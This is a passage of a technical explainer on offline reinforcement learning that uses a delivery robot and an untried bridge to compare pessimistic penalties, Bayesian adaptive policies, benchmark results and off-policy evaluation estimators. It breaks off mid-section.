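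The push also affects actions that the log does contain. In the version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, a policy that always takes an action with share b of the logged choices is penalised by α(1/b − 1) at each decision. If 90% of logged trips used the main road, 9% the side road and 1% the farm track, an α of 0.05 gives a penalty of almost nothing for the main road, about 0.5 for the side road and about 5 for the track. The penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not its count, so at the same 1% share the track would be penalised as heavily with ten thousand recorded trips as with ten, unless someone lowers α. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as the data grow.

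This may explain a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested CQL on mixtures of expert and random data. CQL did worse as the random share grew, even though the expert's actions were still in the log.

MOPO puts the penalty in the world model's rewards. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on imagined steps with the reward

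r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the model predicts 8 for a crossing, with an uncertainty of 4, and is certain about the road. For a single trip, the crossing is then worth 8 − 4λ, compared with 5 for the road, so the robot stays on the road if λ is above 0.75. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts this penalty to train policies for real robots.

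MOReL draws a hard line instead. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, call a pair of situation and action known if they can guarantee that the model's error there is below a set limit. All other pairs count as unknown, even if the model happens to be right about them. Planning then uses the altered model

next situation = HALT if (s, a) is unknown, and the model's prediction otherwise; reward in HALT = −κ at every step

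The agent can never leave HALT. With κ = 8 and γ = 0.9, a crossing is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−80) = −64, compared with 50 for the road. MOReL ends the simulated trip at the first uncertain step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states.

The value of κ can determine whether the policy avoids the HALT state or seeks it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its rule for cutting off rollouts amounts to a HALT state with a reward of 0. This rule is cautious when rewards are positive. But if the company recorded each road trip as a reward of −5, the robot would head for the bridge, because a HALT state with a reward of 0 would be the best available outcome.

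### Setting the penalty weight

Choosing the weight λ in MOPO's penalty amounts to assuming a probability that the bridge holds. If that probability is p, a crossing is worth 8p on average. The penalised value, 8 − 4λ, equals this when λ = 2(1 − p). A weight of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a 90% chance that the bridge holds, and a weight of 1 to a 50% chance. The log contains no evidence about p, so it provides no basis for choosing one weight over another.

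Yu and colleagues derive a weight, assuming u is never smaller than the model's true error. If u is the largest share of probability that the model could be putting on the wrong outcomes, the weight is γ times the largest possible total reward, or 0.9 × 80 = 72 for the robot. Given what is in the log, the prediction for the bridge could be completely wrong, so u has to be 1 there and the penalty is 72. No reward the robot could earn would then make it cross.

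In practice, nobody has such a u. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts and let the user choose λ, which should be higher if u underestimates the error. This u includes ordinary randomness, so a route whose results vary widely gets a penalty even after a million trips. It can also miss an error that all the members share. The five stopping-distance networks were 9 metres off with a spread of only 0.24 metres, so λ would have to be about 38 to cover the error.

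Hiding part of the log gives some evidence about how large the weight should be. Suppose an engineer removes all trips on the side road and trains the model on the rest. The model then predicts 7 for the side road with an uncertainty of 2, but the hidden trips average 6. The error was half the uncertainty, so a weight of 0.5 would have been enough. With that weight the robot crosses the bridge, since 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6. But this calculation assumes that the ratio of error to uncertainty is the same for bridges as for side roads, and only knowledge from outside the log can support that assumption.

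Benchmark researchers usually avoid the problem by testing policies in the real environment. Ni and colleagues state that both their own settings and those of the methods they compare against were chosen this way. They also varied the penalty weight in their long-rollout method on 12 datasets. The average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. The effect differed greatly between datasets. On one, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties significantly lowered the score on six of the eight low-quality datasets. Someone with only a log does not know which case applies.

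### What pessimism gains in theory

A pessimistic learner needs good data about only one good policy. To see why, suppose the dispatcher's log has a thousand trips, with results that have a standard deviation of 3. The margin in the table is two standard errors, or 6 divided by the square root of the number of trips.

| Route | Trips | True value | Estimate | Margin | Estimate minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
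| Main road | 900 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Side road | 90 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Farm track | 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Bridge | 0 | unknown | none | unlimited | none |

A learner that uses only the estimates picks the track, because ten lucky trips gave it the best estimate. A pessimistic learner picks the side road, which is the best route in the log. The data determine the penalty here, since the margins are calculated from trip counts, but this works only for routes with trips in the log.

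Yu and colleagues prove the general version for learned models. Let m(π) be λ times the total discounted uncertainty along the path of policy π, and suppose u really is an upper bound on the model's error. The model's value for π is then wrong by at most m(π). Subtracting the penalty lowers it by another m(π), so the penalised value lies between the true value minus 2m(π) and the true value. The learner picks the policy with the highest penalised value. Its true value is at least that high, and therefore

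true value of the chosen policy ≥ true value of π − 2m(π), for every policy π

If the best policy stays where the model is accurate, m is small for that policy and the learner does almost as well as it. Large model errors elsewhere do no harm, because the penalty keeps them from making a bad policy look good.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the corresponding result for value learning. Their algorithm subtracts a margin of error from each estimated action value, and the policy it learns falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The data need not cover other policies. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

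Kidambi and colleagues express the remaining loss through time. With unlimited data and perfect planning, MOReL falls short of the best policy by at most

2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

where R is the largest reward in absolute size and T is the step at which the best policy first meets an unknown pair. For the robot, the factor in front is 160. If the best policy stays on known ground for 50 steps, the loss is at most 0.8, and after 20 steps it is at most 19. The bridge comes at the first step, so the bound is 160, the whole distance between the best and the worst possible totals. Kidambi and colleagues show that this is close to the best guarantee any offline method could offer.

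These results hold only if the margins are valid, and a margin computed from counts is valid only if the log records everything that influenced the choice of action. In the windy example, the margin would be small, but the estimate for crossing would still be 3.2 too high.

### A pessimistic universal agent

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same idea to an ideal Bayesian agent, which has unlimited computing power and weighs many possible worlds. Their version keeps only the most probable hypotheses, adding them in order of probability until their weights sum to a chosen number β, and follows the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

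With β = 0.95, a robot that assigns a 10% probability to the bridge being weak has to keep that hypothesis. Its worst case for crossing is then 0, so it takes the road. If the probability were 4%, the hypothesis that the bridge is sound would reach 0.95 on its own, and the robot would cross. A higher β makes the agent more cautious.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as its designers like, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if the designers have not listed the events they fear.

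This guarantee requires, roughly, that the agent's hypotheses include worlds where the new event is followed by the worst possible rewards. Leike and Hutter used much the same hypothesis in their dogmatic prior to trap an agent in a poor policy. Here it keeps the agent within what its mentor has shown to be survivable, so the agent also avoids a safe bridge until the mentor crosses one. The guarantee of matching the mentor applies to an agent that can ask for help while it acts, so it does not cover a policy trained once on a fixed log.

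### Penalising some unseen actions and rewarding others

Recent methods are designed to keep this protection while giving up fewer good actions. DOSER (Wang et al., 2026) evaluates each unfamiliar action by its predicted consequences. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples.

1. One diffusion model learns which actions the log contains in each situation, and another learns which situations it contains.
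2. To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it and lets the model restore it. A large restoration error marks the action as unfamiliar. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the errors on the log itself.
3. For an unfamiliar action, a learned dynamics model predicts the next situation. DOSER counts the action as beneficial if that situation is familiar and has at least as high a value as the one that would follow the best familiar action. Otherwise the action counts as detrimental.
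4. Training pulls the values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible value. It pulls the value of a beneficial action towards that of the best familiar action, plus a bonus for the better next situation.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine datasets of walking robots, where 100 is expert performance. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that penalises all unfamiliar actions equally, which averaged 91.6. The selective treatment therefore added 1.6 points, with the largest gain, 4.2, on the varied data one robot produced while learning to run. Most of DOSER's performance comes from recognising and penalising unfamiliar actions.

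The bridge is a hard case for step 3. Whether it holds or collapses, the robot ends up back at the depot, which is as familiar as any situation in the log and has the same value as it does after a road trip. If the dynamics model predicts this correctly, DOSER counts the crossing as beneficial and trains its value towards that of the road, up to a constant factor. The rule ignores the fact that the reward for crossing is unknown. In general, the method judges unseen actions using a dynamics model that has no data on them, and Wang and colleagues name this dependence on the model as a main limitation.

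### Benchmark scores and what produces them

The next table compares both families on the same nine datasets from D4RL, the standard benchmark. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data are everything collected while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" data add an expert's runs. The figures are averages of scores from Wang and colleagues and from Ni and colleagues. VIPO, a model-based pessimistic method from 2025, had the highest average in the comparison by Ni and colleagues.

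| Method | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 63.8 | 62.4 | 99.6 | 75.3 |
| IQL | 64.0 | 70.9 | 95.9 | 77.0 |
| CQL | 58.3 | 72.6 | 101.9 | 77.6 |
| MOPO | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 85.2 |
| DOSER | 86.1 | 87.3 | 106.2 | 93.2 |
| VIPO | 93.6 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 100.8 |

(Wang and colleagues print an average of 83.3 for IQL, but the nine scores they list average 77.0.)

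The older methods score similarly on medium-expert data, where staying close to the logged data is enough to do well. MOPO's advantage over TD3+BC is largest on replay data, at about 25 points, because varied experience gives a world model more to learn from. DOSER scores highest in its own paper, but in a comparison that excludes the strongest model-based methods. Small differences between scores mean little because the scores come from studies that tuned their methods separately.

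High scores on these datasets may also depend less on the learned values than they appear to. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained on many benchmark datasets performed well even when every reward was replaced with zero or had its sign reversed. The paper's explanation is that pessimism gives an agent a reason to stay within the data for as long as possible. Staying within the data is already a good policy if they come mostly from competent behaviour.

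With all rewards set to 0, MOReL assigns the delivery robot's road a value of 0 and the bridge a value of −72. With reversed rewards, the road is worth −50 and the bridge −80. In both cases the robot delivers its parcels by road, as it would with the correct rewards. Data from walking robots have a similar bias because an episode ends when the robot falls. Long recordings therefore show robots that stayed upright, and an agent that stays within the data learns to stay upright.

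Low sensitivity to rewards is useful if the rewards are unreliable and the logged behaviour is good. But it weakens benchmark scores as evidence that a method can tell good actions from bad ones. A team with a simulator can test for it by retraining with all rewards set to zero. If performance barely changes, it comes mostly from the dataset and the pessimism, and the same method may do poorly on a log of mostly bad decisions.

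### Matching the method to the dataset

Restricting the policy to actions in the data is well suited to logs from one skilled operator. Such logs contain few mistakes, so a model trained on them predicts the consequences of mistakes badly, and the policy has little to gain from leaving the data. In the original tests by Yu and colleagues, MOPO scored 23.7 on medium-expert data for the one-legged Hopper robot, while plain imitation scored 111.9. Ni and colleagues list a score of 81.6 for MOPO on a later version of that dataset. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) still cautions that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance when the data contain it.

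A model with a penalty has the advantage when the data are varied or the goal is new. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the rewards to encourage jumping as well. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same kind of planner without a penalty and 1,070 for the best method that restricted actions. Going beyond the data helped here because the model had learned enough from running about how the body moves.

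Some logs contain every step a task needs, but no single run that completes it, as when a robot has explored different parts of a maze on different days. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods which only evaluate the behaviour policy do very poorly on such tasks, while IQL can combine steps from different runs. World models have also performed poorly on the same mazes. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to their method on these mazes, its average score fell from 43 to 12 or less.

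| The log | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator, little variation | Imitation, TD3+BC or BCQ | The policy does little better than the operator |
| Good steps scattered over many mediocre runs | IQL or BCQ | The settings hide rare good actions |
| Varied and mostly mediocre behaviour | MOPO, MOReL or a newer model-based method | Ensemble members share an error, so the penalty misses it |
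| Varied behaviour, but for a different goal | MOPO, with new rewards | The new goal depends on physics the log never shows |
| A small share of expert data among random data | IQL, or CQL with a low α | The penalty falls on the expert's actions because they are rare |
| The promising action never appears | Any of these, to find the best supported alternative | The policy gives up a better action without any sign that it exists |

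The last row describes the depot. With a strong enough restriction or penalty, every method in the table sends the robot down the long road, and the company earns 5 per trip whether or not the bridge would have held.

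## Averaging over possible worlds instead of assuming the worst

With a strong enough penalty, the robot takes the long road whether it has one delivery left or a thousand. But the number of deliveries matters, because a robot that tries the bridge early and finds it sound can use it on every later trip. A Bayesian learner accounts for this by keeping a probability distribution over the worlds that fit the log and looking for the policy with the highest average return across them, where the policy can react to what happens during use.

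### Ten deliveries instead of one

For a single delivery, crossing is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the bridge holds, is above 0.625. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make and would survive a collapse. Without discounting, its total reward depends on its plan as follows.

| Plan | Bridge holds | Bridge collapses | Average if p = 0.5 | Average if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
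| Always take the road | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cross once, then choose | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 48.5 |
| Always cross | 80 | 0 | 40 | 8 |

A robot that crosses once and then chooses its route averages 80p + 45(1 − p), the same as for endless trips with γ = 0.9, so this again beats always taking the road when p is above 1/7. The gain comes from reacting to the result of the first crossing. At p = 0.5, a robot that fixes its number of crossings in advance averages at most 50.

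*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an uncertain action is worth trying when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from trying it. The first crossing loses 5 − 8p on average compared with the road. If the bridge holds, the robot gains 3 on each of the nine remaining trips, so the expected benefit is 27p. The benefit exceeds the loss when p is above 1/7, as before. For N deliveries the threshold is 5/(3N + 5), which is 1/61 when N = 100.

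However, the robot must be able to use the result. The threshold stays at 5/8 if a collapse destroys the robot or if its software resets after each delivery and loses the result.

None of this arithmetic provides a value for p, which still comes from the prior, the robot's belief before it saw any data.

A worst-case learner needs a list of possible worlds but not their probabilities. It compares the lowest result of each plan and picks the road, which guarantees 50. Choosing by the Bayesian average gives no such guarantee, and the quality of the choice depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

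### The unknown world as a hidden variable

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe an agent with limited data as facing an epistemic POMDP, in which it does not know which of several possible worlds it is in.

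Each episode begins with a random draw of one world M from the posterior P(M | D), the distribution over worlds after seeing the data D. The agent acts in that world until the episode ends. It sees its ordinary situation s, but the full state is the pair (M, s). The goal is to find the policy π that maximises

Σ P(M | D) · J(π, M), where P(M | D) is proportional to P(M) · P(D | M)

J(π, M) is the policy's expected return in world M, and P(M) is the prior. In the robot example, M has either a sound bridge or a weak one. M stays fixed throughout the episode, so the robot learns from one crossing how all later ones will go.

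The best policy for such a problem usually needs a memory. In one experiment in the 2021 paper, an agent has to name the object in an image and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard learner repeated its wrong answer indefinitely, because its situation had not changed. Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. With a memory, it tries the more likely label first and then the other, and needs 1.2 guesses on average. The best it can do without a memory is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which takes 1.8 guesses on average.

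A Bayesian policy may choose an action that it would never take if it knew which world it was in. Suppose the robot can stop to inspect the bridge's supports and then continue by road, which makes that trip worth 4. It would cross at once if it knew the bridge was sound, and take the road without stopping if it knew the bridge was weak. But with p = 0.3 and ten deliveries, inspecting first averages 57.1, compared with 55.5 for a trial crossing and 50 for the road.

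Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's score in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in real use if the true world is a random draw from the prior. Nobody can check this condition from the logged data.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to offline learning in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. They prove that in some problems the best policy that reacts only to the current situation does far worse than one that adapts. Their method, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions, weights them equally at the start of an episode, and then lowers the weight of those whose predictions do not match what happens.

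After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a cautious version. After training on 1,000 mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, respectively. The gains on simulated walking robots were small, which the researchers attribute to data that rarely fit several clearly different hypotheses.

They also describe a driver who tries a side street that few recorded trips used, and turns back if the traffic is bad. If no recorded trips had used the side street, they would expect no improvement over a cautious driver. The untried bridge is also missing from the data. An ideal Bayesian robot can still benefit from trying it, but a learned ensemble has to get its hypotheses about the bridge from another source.

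### A hundred pulls on two levers

The two-lever experiment by Ni and colleagues tests such a case. The agent trained on a log of pulls from one lever, which paid out half the time, and then had 100 pulls to use on either lever. Agents trained with a heavy enough uncertainty penalty always pulled the familiar lever. The agent trained without a penalty used an ensemble whose estimates of the other lever's payout rate ranged from well below 0.5 to well above it. This agent learned to try the other lever briefly and then stay with the better one.

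Trying the unseen lever lost a few rewards when it was worse and gained many when it was better. For example, ten trial pulls on a lever that pays out 10% of the time would lose 4 rewards on average, while using a lever that pays out 90% of the time for all 100 pulls would gain 40. But the agent tried the unseen lever only because the ensemble's estimates fell on both sides of 0.5. If every estimate had been below 0.5, the agent would have had no reason to try it.

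Ni and colleagues also prove that on some datasets the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case one by a definite margin. They compare each candidate world's error along the policy's path with its error on the log. The worst-case analysis uses the largest ratio of the first error to the second, which is infinite if any candidate fits the log perfectly but is wrong along the path. The Bayesian analysis averages each error over the candidates before dividing, so its ratio can stay finite if other candidates fit the log imperfectly. In the bridge example, both worlds fit the log perfectly, so the Bayesian ratio for crossing is infinite too. The proof avoids this by including a few samples of the better action in the data.

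### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

The full method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), extends the approach from levers to simulated robots.

1. Train 100 world models on the log.
2. Pick a logged situation, together with the history that led to it, and pick one of the models.
3. Run the policy in that model until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the log.
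4. Update the action values and the policy on a mixture of imagined and logged steps, then return to step 2.

The policy is a recurrent network, so it remembers earlier steps in the episode. Each rollout uses the same model throughout, which keeps the hidden world fixed. If the model changed at every step, the imagined bridge could hold on one trip and collapse on the next, and the policy could not learn from a trial crossing whether the bridge was safe.

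NEUBAY does not penalise unsupported actions, so it relies on long rollouts to limit overestimation. Longer rollouts reduce the weight of the learned value at the end of each rollout. The table shows the average score on 12 datasets of walking robots when Ni and colleagues changed only the rollout length.

| Length of rollouts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Until disagreement is too high | 80.1 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
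| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 3 steps | 14.8 |

When stricter uncertainty limits cut rollouts short, estimated values often rose far above the policies' actual returns. In most tasks with long episodes, NEUBAY's typical rollouts lasted 64 to 512 steps, and the longest lasted 256 to 1,000.

Such long rollouts need a model whose errors do not explode. Layer normalisation limits how far the robot's predicted state can move in one step, so after H steps it is at most H times that limit from where it began. Without layer normalisation, the median error exploded in 12 of 18 tests.

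If rollouts stop at high disagreement, and the models disagree about the bridge more than about anything in the log, every rollout ends right after the first imagined crossing. The policy then never practises what to do with the result, and the value of having tried the bridge remains an extrapolation. In the lever experiment, rollouts ran for all 100 pulls, so the agent could practise trying a lever and then choosing. NEUBAY's robot results are therefore weaker evidence about wholly untried actions than the lever experiment is.

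### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with cautious methods on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking robots (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot arm handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

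NEUBAY trails on average in every group, although the comparison favours the cautious methods because NEUBAY is set against the best of many in each group. Results vary more across individual datasets, and NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33, with a statistically significant lead on 3 of those. On data from a two-legged robot moving at random, it scored 34.1, compared with 27.9 for the best earlier method.

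The type of data explains much of the variation. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The narrow-coverage group includes most of the mazes, where the robot receives a reward only at the goal. NEUBAY's robot often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls.

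Ni and colleagues tested how much memory contributed by replacing the policy with one that uses only the current situation. The average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking robots and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones, so the walking results are mainly evidence that long rollouts can replace a penalty. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, the average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3, so learning during use clearly mattered there. The mazes were also where NEUBAY was furthest behind the best cautious method.

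### Reading an ensemble as a probability

Suppose 90 of the 100 models predict that the bridge will hold. A Bayesian agent that treats the ensemble as its posterior acts as if p were 0.9. But the log contains no evidence for this split, which reflects the models' random starting weights and shared architecture. An ensemble with a different design might fit the log equally well, with only 10 of its 100 models predicting that the bridge will hold. The agent would try the bridge even for a single delivery if it used the first ensemble, but would take the road even for ten deliveries if it used the second.

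For a hundred deliveries, the threshold is below 2%, so a trial is worthwhile under both ensembles. The exact value of p matters less when the robot has more time to use what it learns. However, a finite ensemble gives zero probability to any world that none of its members represents. If all 100 models predict a collapse, the robot never tries the bridge, even with a million deliveries ahead. Adding members helps in practice. NEUBAY's average on the D4RL walking robots fell to 65.9 when it used only five. But the members of a larger ensemble can still share an error.

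In their position paper, Ni and colleagues accept that exact posteriors usually can't be computed and that disagreement is only a proxy. They suggest taking the prior from a model pretrained on broad data about how the world behaves. In the bridge example, the prior would reflect how often similar bridges hold, which is evidence from outside the log.

Another reply is that cautious methods also depend on an assumed p. In the MOPO example, a penalty weight of 1 had the same effect on a single delivery as assuming a 50% chance that the bridge holds. An engineer can dispute a stated probability more easily than a penalty weight. This argument supports writing down a prior, but not using an ensemble's split as one, because nobody chose that split.

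### Learning on the real system

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main argument for pessimism is that an offline learner cannot, during training, correct its optimism by visiting the parts of the environment it is uncertain about.

Advocates of the Bayesian approach reply that deployment also produces data. Ni and colleagues argue that a policy that has almost ruled out an action may struggle to rediscover it, even if training continues online. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that when a cautious policy also collects the data, it leaves uncertain regions unsampled.

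But a robot that learns during use first tests the bridge on a real delivery. When returns are averaged, a collapse is treated as a loss that later trips can make up for. That is reasonable if the same company bears the loss and receives the gains, and if someone has agreed to the experiment, but less so if one patient is harmed and the next one benefits.

Caution and adaptation can be combined. The position paper accepts that some conservatism may remain necessary, and the NEUBAY paper recommends restoring the penalty where safety is critical. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a real race car started from a policy trained offline with an uncertainty penalty and improved to near-optimal driving while meeting its safety constraint throughout. In a simulated balancing task from the same paper, more pessimism made the agent meet its constraints more reliably but lowered its performance.

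Another option is to postpone choosing how cautious to be. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, and selects among them during use, which still requires trials on the real system. In its first experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task was unchanged, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings.

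### When both approaches choose the same action

Averaging and worst-case choice agree if one policy is best in every world that fits the log. If crossing a sound bridge were worth only 4, for example, both would choose the road. A policy that is best only in the likelier world can still have a lower average than another policy. With p = 0.6, always crossing averages 48 over ten deliveries, less than the road's 50. The approaches also tend to agree when the log contains plenty of evidence about every action worth considering, because the worlds that fit it then differ little.

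Whether the two approaches agree about the untried bridge depends on p and on how the worst-case learner chooses its list of worlds. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, with β set to 0.95, ignores the possibility of a weak bridge only if p is at least 0.95. If the robot has ten deliveries to make and would survive a collapse, both approaches take the road when p is below 1/7 and the bridge when p is at least 0.95. Between those values, the averaging robot tries the bridge and the pessimistic one stays on the road. With a single delivery, or if a collapse would destroy the robot, they disagree only when p is between 0.625 and 0.95.

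## Testing a model before relying on it

A robot's designers may choose caution or averaging, but the company still has to decide whether to trust the resulting model. The usual first test measures the model's error on logged trips held back from training. All of those trips took the long road, so a model that values the bridge at 8 can get the same score as one that values it at 0.

A few bridge crossings in the log hardly improve this test. Suppose one trip in a thousand goes over the bridge. A model that is perfect on the road but wrong by 8 on every crossing has an average squared error of 64/1,000, or 0.064. A model that is off by 0.5 on every trip has an average squared error of 0.25. The first model scores better, although only the second is accurate enough to choose between the road and the bridge. The held-back trips come from the same behaviour policy as the rest, so the test measures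 error on what that policy did.

### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data that another policy produced. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe two basic approaches. The direct method fits a model of the rewards and averages its predictions for the new policy's actions, so it inherits the model's errors. Importance weighting uses only logged rewards, and gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often:

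estimate = average over the log of [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ] · r

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes the logged action a in situation s, and π_b(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy took it.

In a small test case, the dispatcher who watched the wind chose the bridge for 90% of calm trips and 10% of windy ones. This time the log records the probability of choosing the bridge for each trip. The new policy always takes the bridge.

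| Logged trips | Number | Reward per trip | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, calm | 450 | 8 | 1/0.9 | 4,000 |
| Bridge, windy | 50 | 0 | 1/0.1 | 0 |
| Road, any weather | 500 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each windy crossing is weighted to count as ten windy trips, so dividing 4,000 by the thousand trips gives the true average of 4 instead of the misleading 7.2. The log doesn't need to record the wind, as long as it records the probability the dispatcher used. If someone instead estimates that probability from a log without wind data, it comes out as 50% for every trip, and the weighted estimate is 7.2 again.

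The method becomes unreliable when the new policy depends on rare actions. Suppose the dispatcher randomly sends 1% of trips down a side road where every trip is worth exactly 6. To evaluate a policy that always takes the side road, the method gives each of those trips a weight of 100. A log of a thousand trips contains about ten of them, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen, and the estimate would then be 4.2 or 7.8. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes how the effective sample collapses, here from a thousand trips to about ten, when a new policy always takes one action that the old policy rarely took.

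For plans with several steps, a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions by coin toss and the new policy makes one fixed choice at each of ten steps, a run that matches all ten choices has a weight of 1,024 and every other run has a weight of 0. A log of a thousand runs has about a 38% chance of containing no match, which would make the estimate 0. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance easily grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point helps reduce the variance, as does dividing by the average weight, though the second change introduces some bias.

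### Correcting a model with logged outcomes

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

estimate = average over the log of { r̂(s, π) + [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ] · ( r − r̂(s, a) ) }

The first term, r̂(s, π), is the reward the model predicts for the new policy. The second is the model's error on the logged action, multiplied by the usual weight.

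Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5.8 for the side road and the true value is 6. Each logged side-road trip then adds 100 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.02 to the prediction. The estimate is 5.94 with seven such trips and 6.06 with thirteen, instead of 4.2 and 7.8. It varies less because the weights multiply only the model's error of 0.2 rather than the whole reward of 6.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct. If the model is correct, the errors in the second term average to zero whatever the weights are. If the probabilities are correct, the second term removes the model's error on average. Jiang and Li extend the estimator to many steps by applying the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end.

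Randomness in the outcomes limits how much this helps. If side-road rewards had a standard deviation of 3, ten trips would typically leave an error of about 0.95, even with a perfect model. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that the variance of each correction is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of the logged action. The company also has to keep the evaluation trips separate from those used to fit the model or choose the policy. Otherwise, the same lucky trips that may have led the company to choose a policy would also inflate its evaluation.

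### Nothing to reweight

The original log contains no crossings. For a policy that always crosses, every logged trip has a weight of 0, so importance weighting gives an estimate of 0. This happens to be correct if the bridge collapses, but is 8 too low if it holds. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, in general, the estimate leaves out exactly the expected reward from actions the behaviour policy never takes.

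Omitting rewards from a policy's estimated value lowers the estimate if they are positive and raises it if they are negative. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time, a learner may choose it even with unlimited data.

The doubly robust estimator fails differently. All the corrections have a weight of 0, so the estimate is just the model's prediction for the bridge. Every logged trip contributes the same number, so the calculated standard error is zero and the estimate looks perfectly precise.

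Missing support lowers the average weight, which should otherwise be close to 1. The shortfall is the share of the new policy's choices that have no support. In the road-only log, the weights average 0.5 for a policy that crosses on half its trips and 0 for one that always crosses. An average near 1 is only weak reassurance in a small log, because chance alone can move the average a long way when the weights are large.

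Sachdeva and colleagues tested three ways of handling unsupported actions: forbidding them, filling in their rewards with a model, and allowing only policies that seldom take them. They found the last particularly effective for learning. But only filling in rewards produces a value for the bridge, and that value is an extrapolation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that these methods cannot handle entirely new actions or a behaviour policy that always makes the same choice, and the depot has both problems.

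### A certificate computed from the training data

Importance weights can also help determine when a model is good enough to choose between actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this for world models that generate video. In one example, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. The first model's video is sharp and shows the tip arriving, but the action fails when the arm carries it out. With Kim and colleagues' method, the video of the same scene shows a blurred arm, but the planner picks the best action available.

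They measure decisions by regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one. It is 0 for the best action and averages 1 for a random one. They trace planning failures to two factors:

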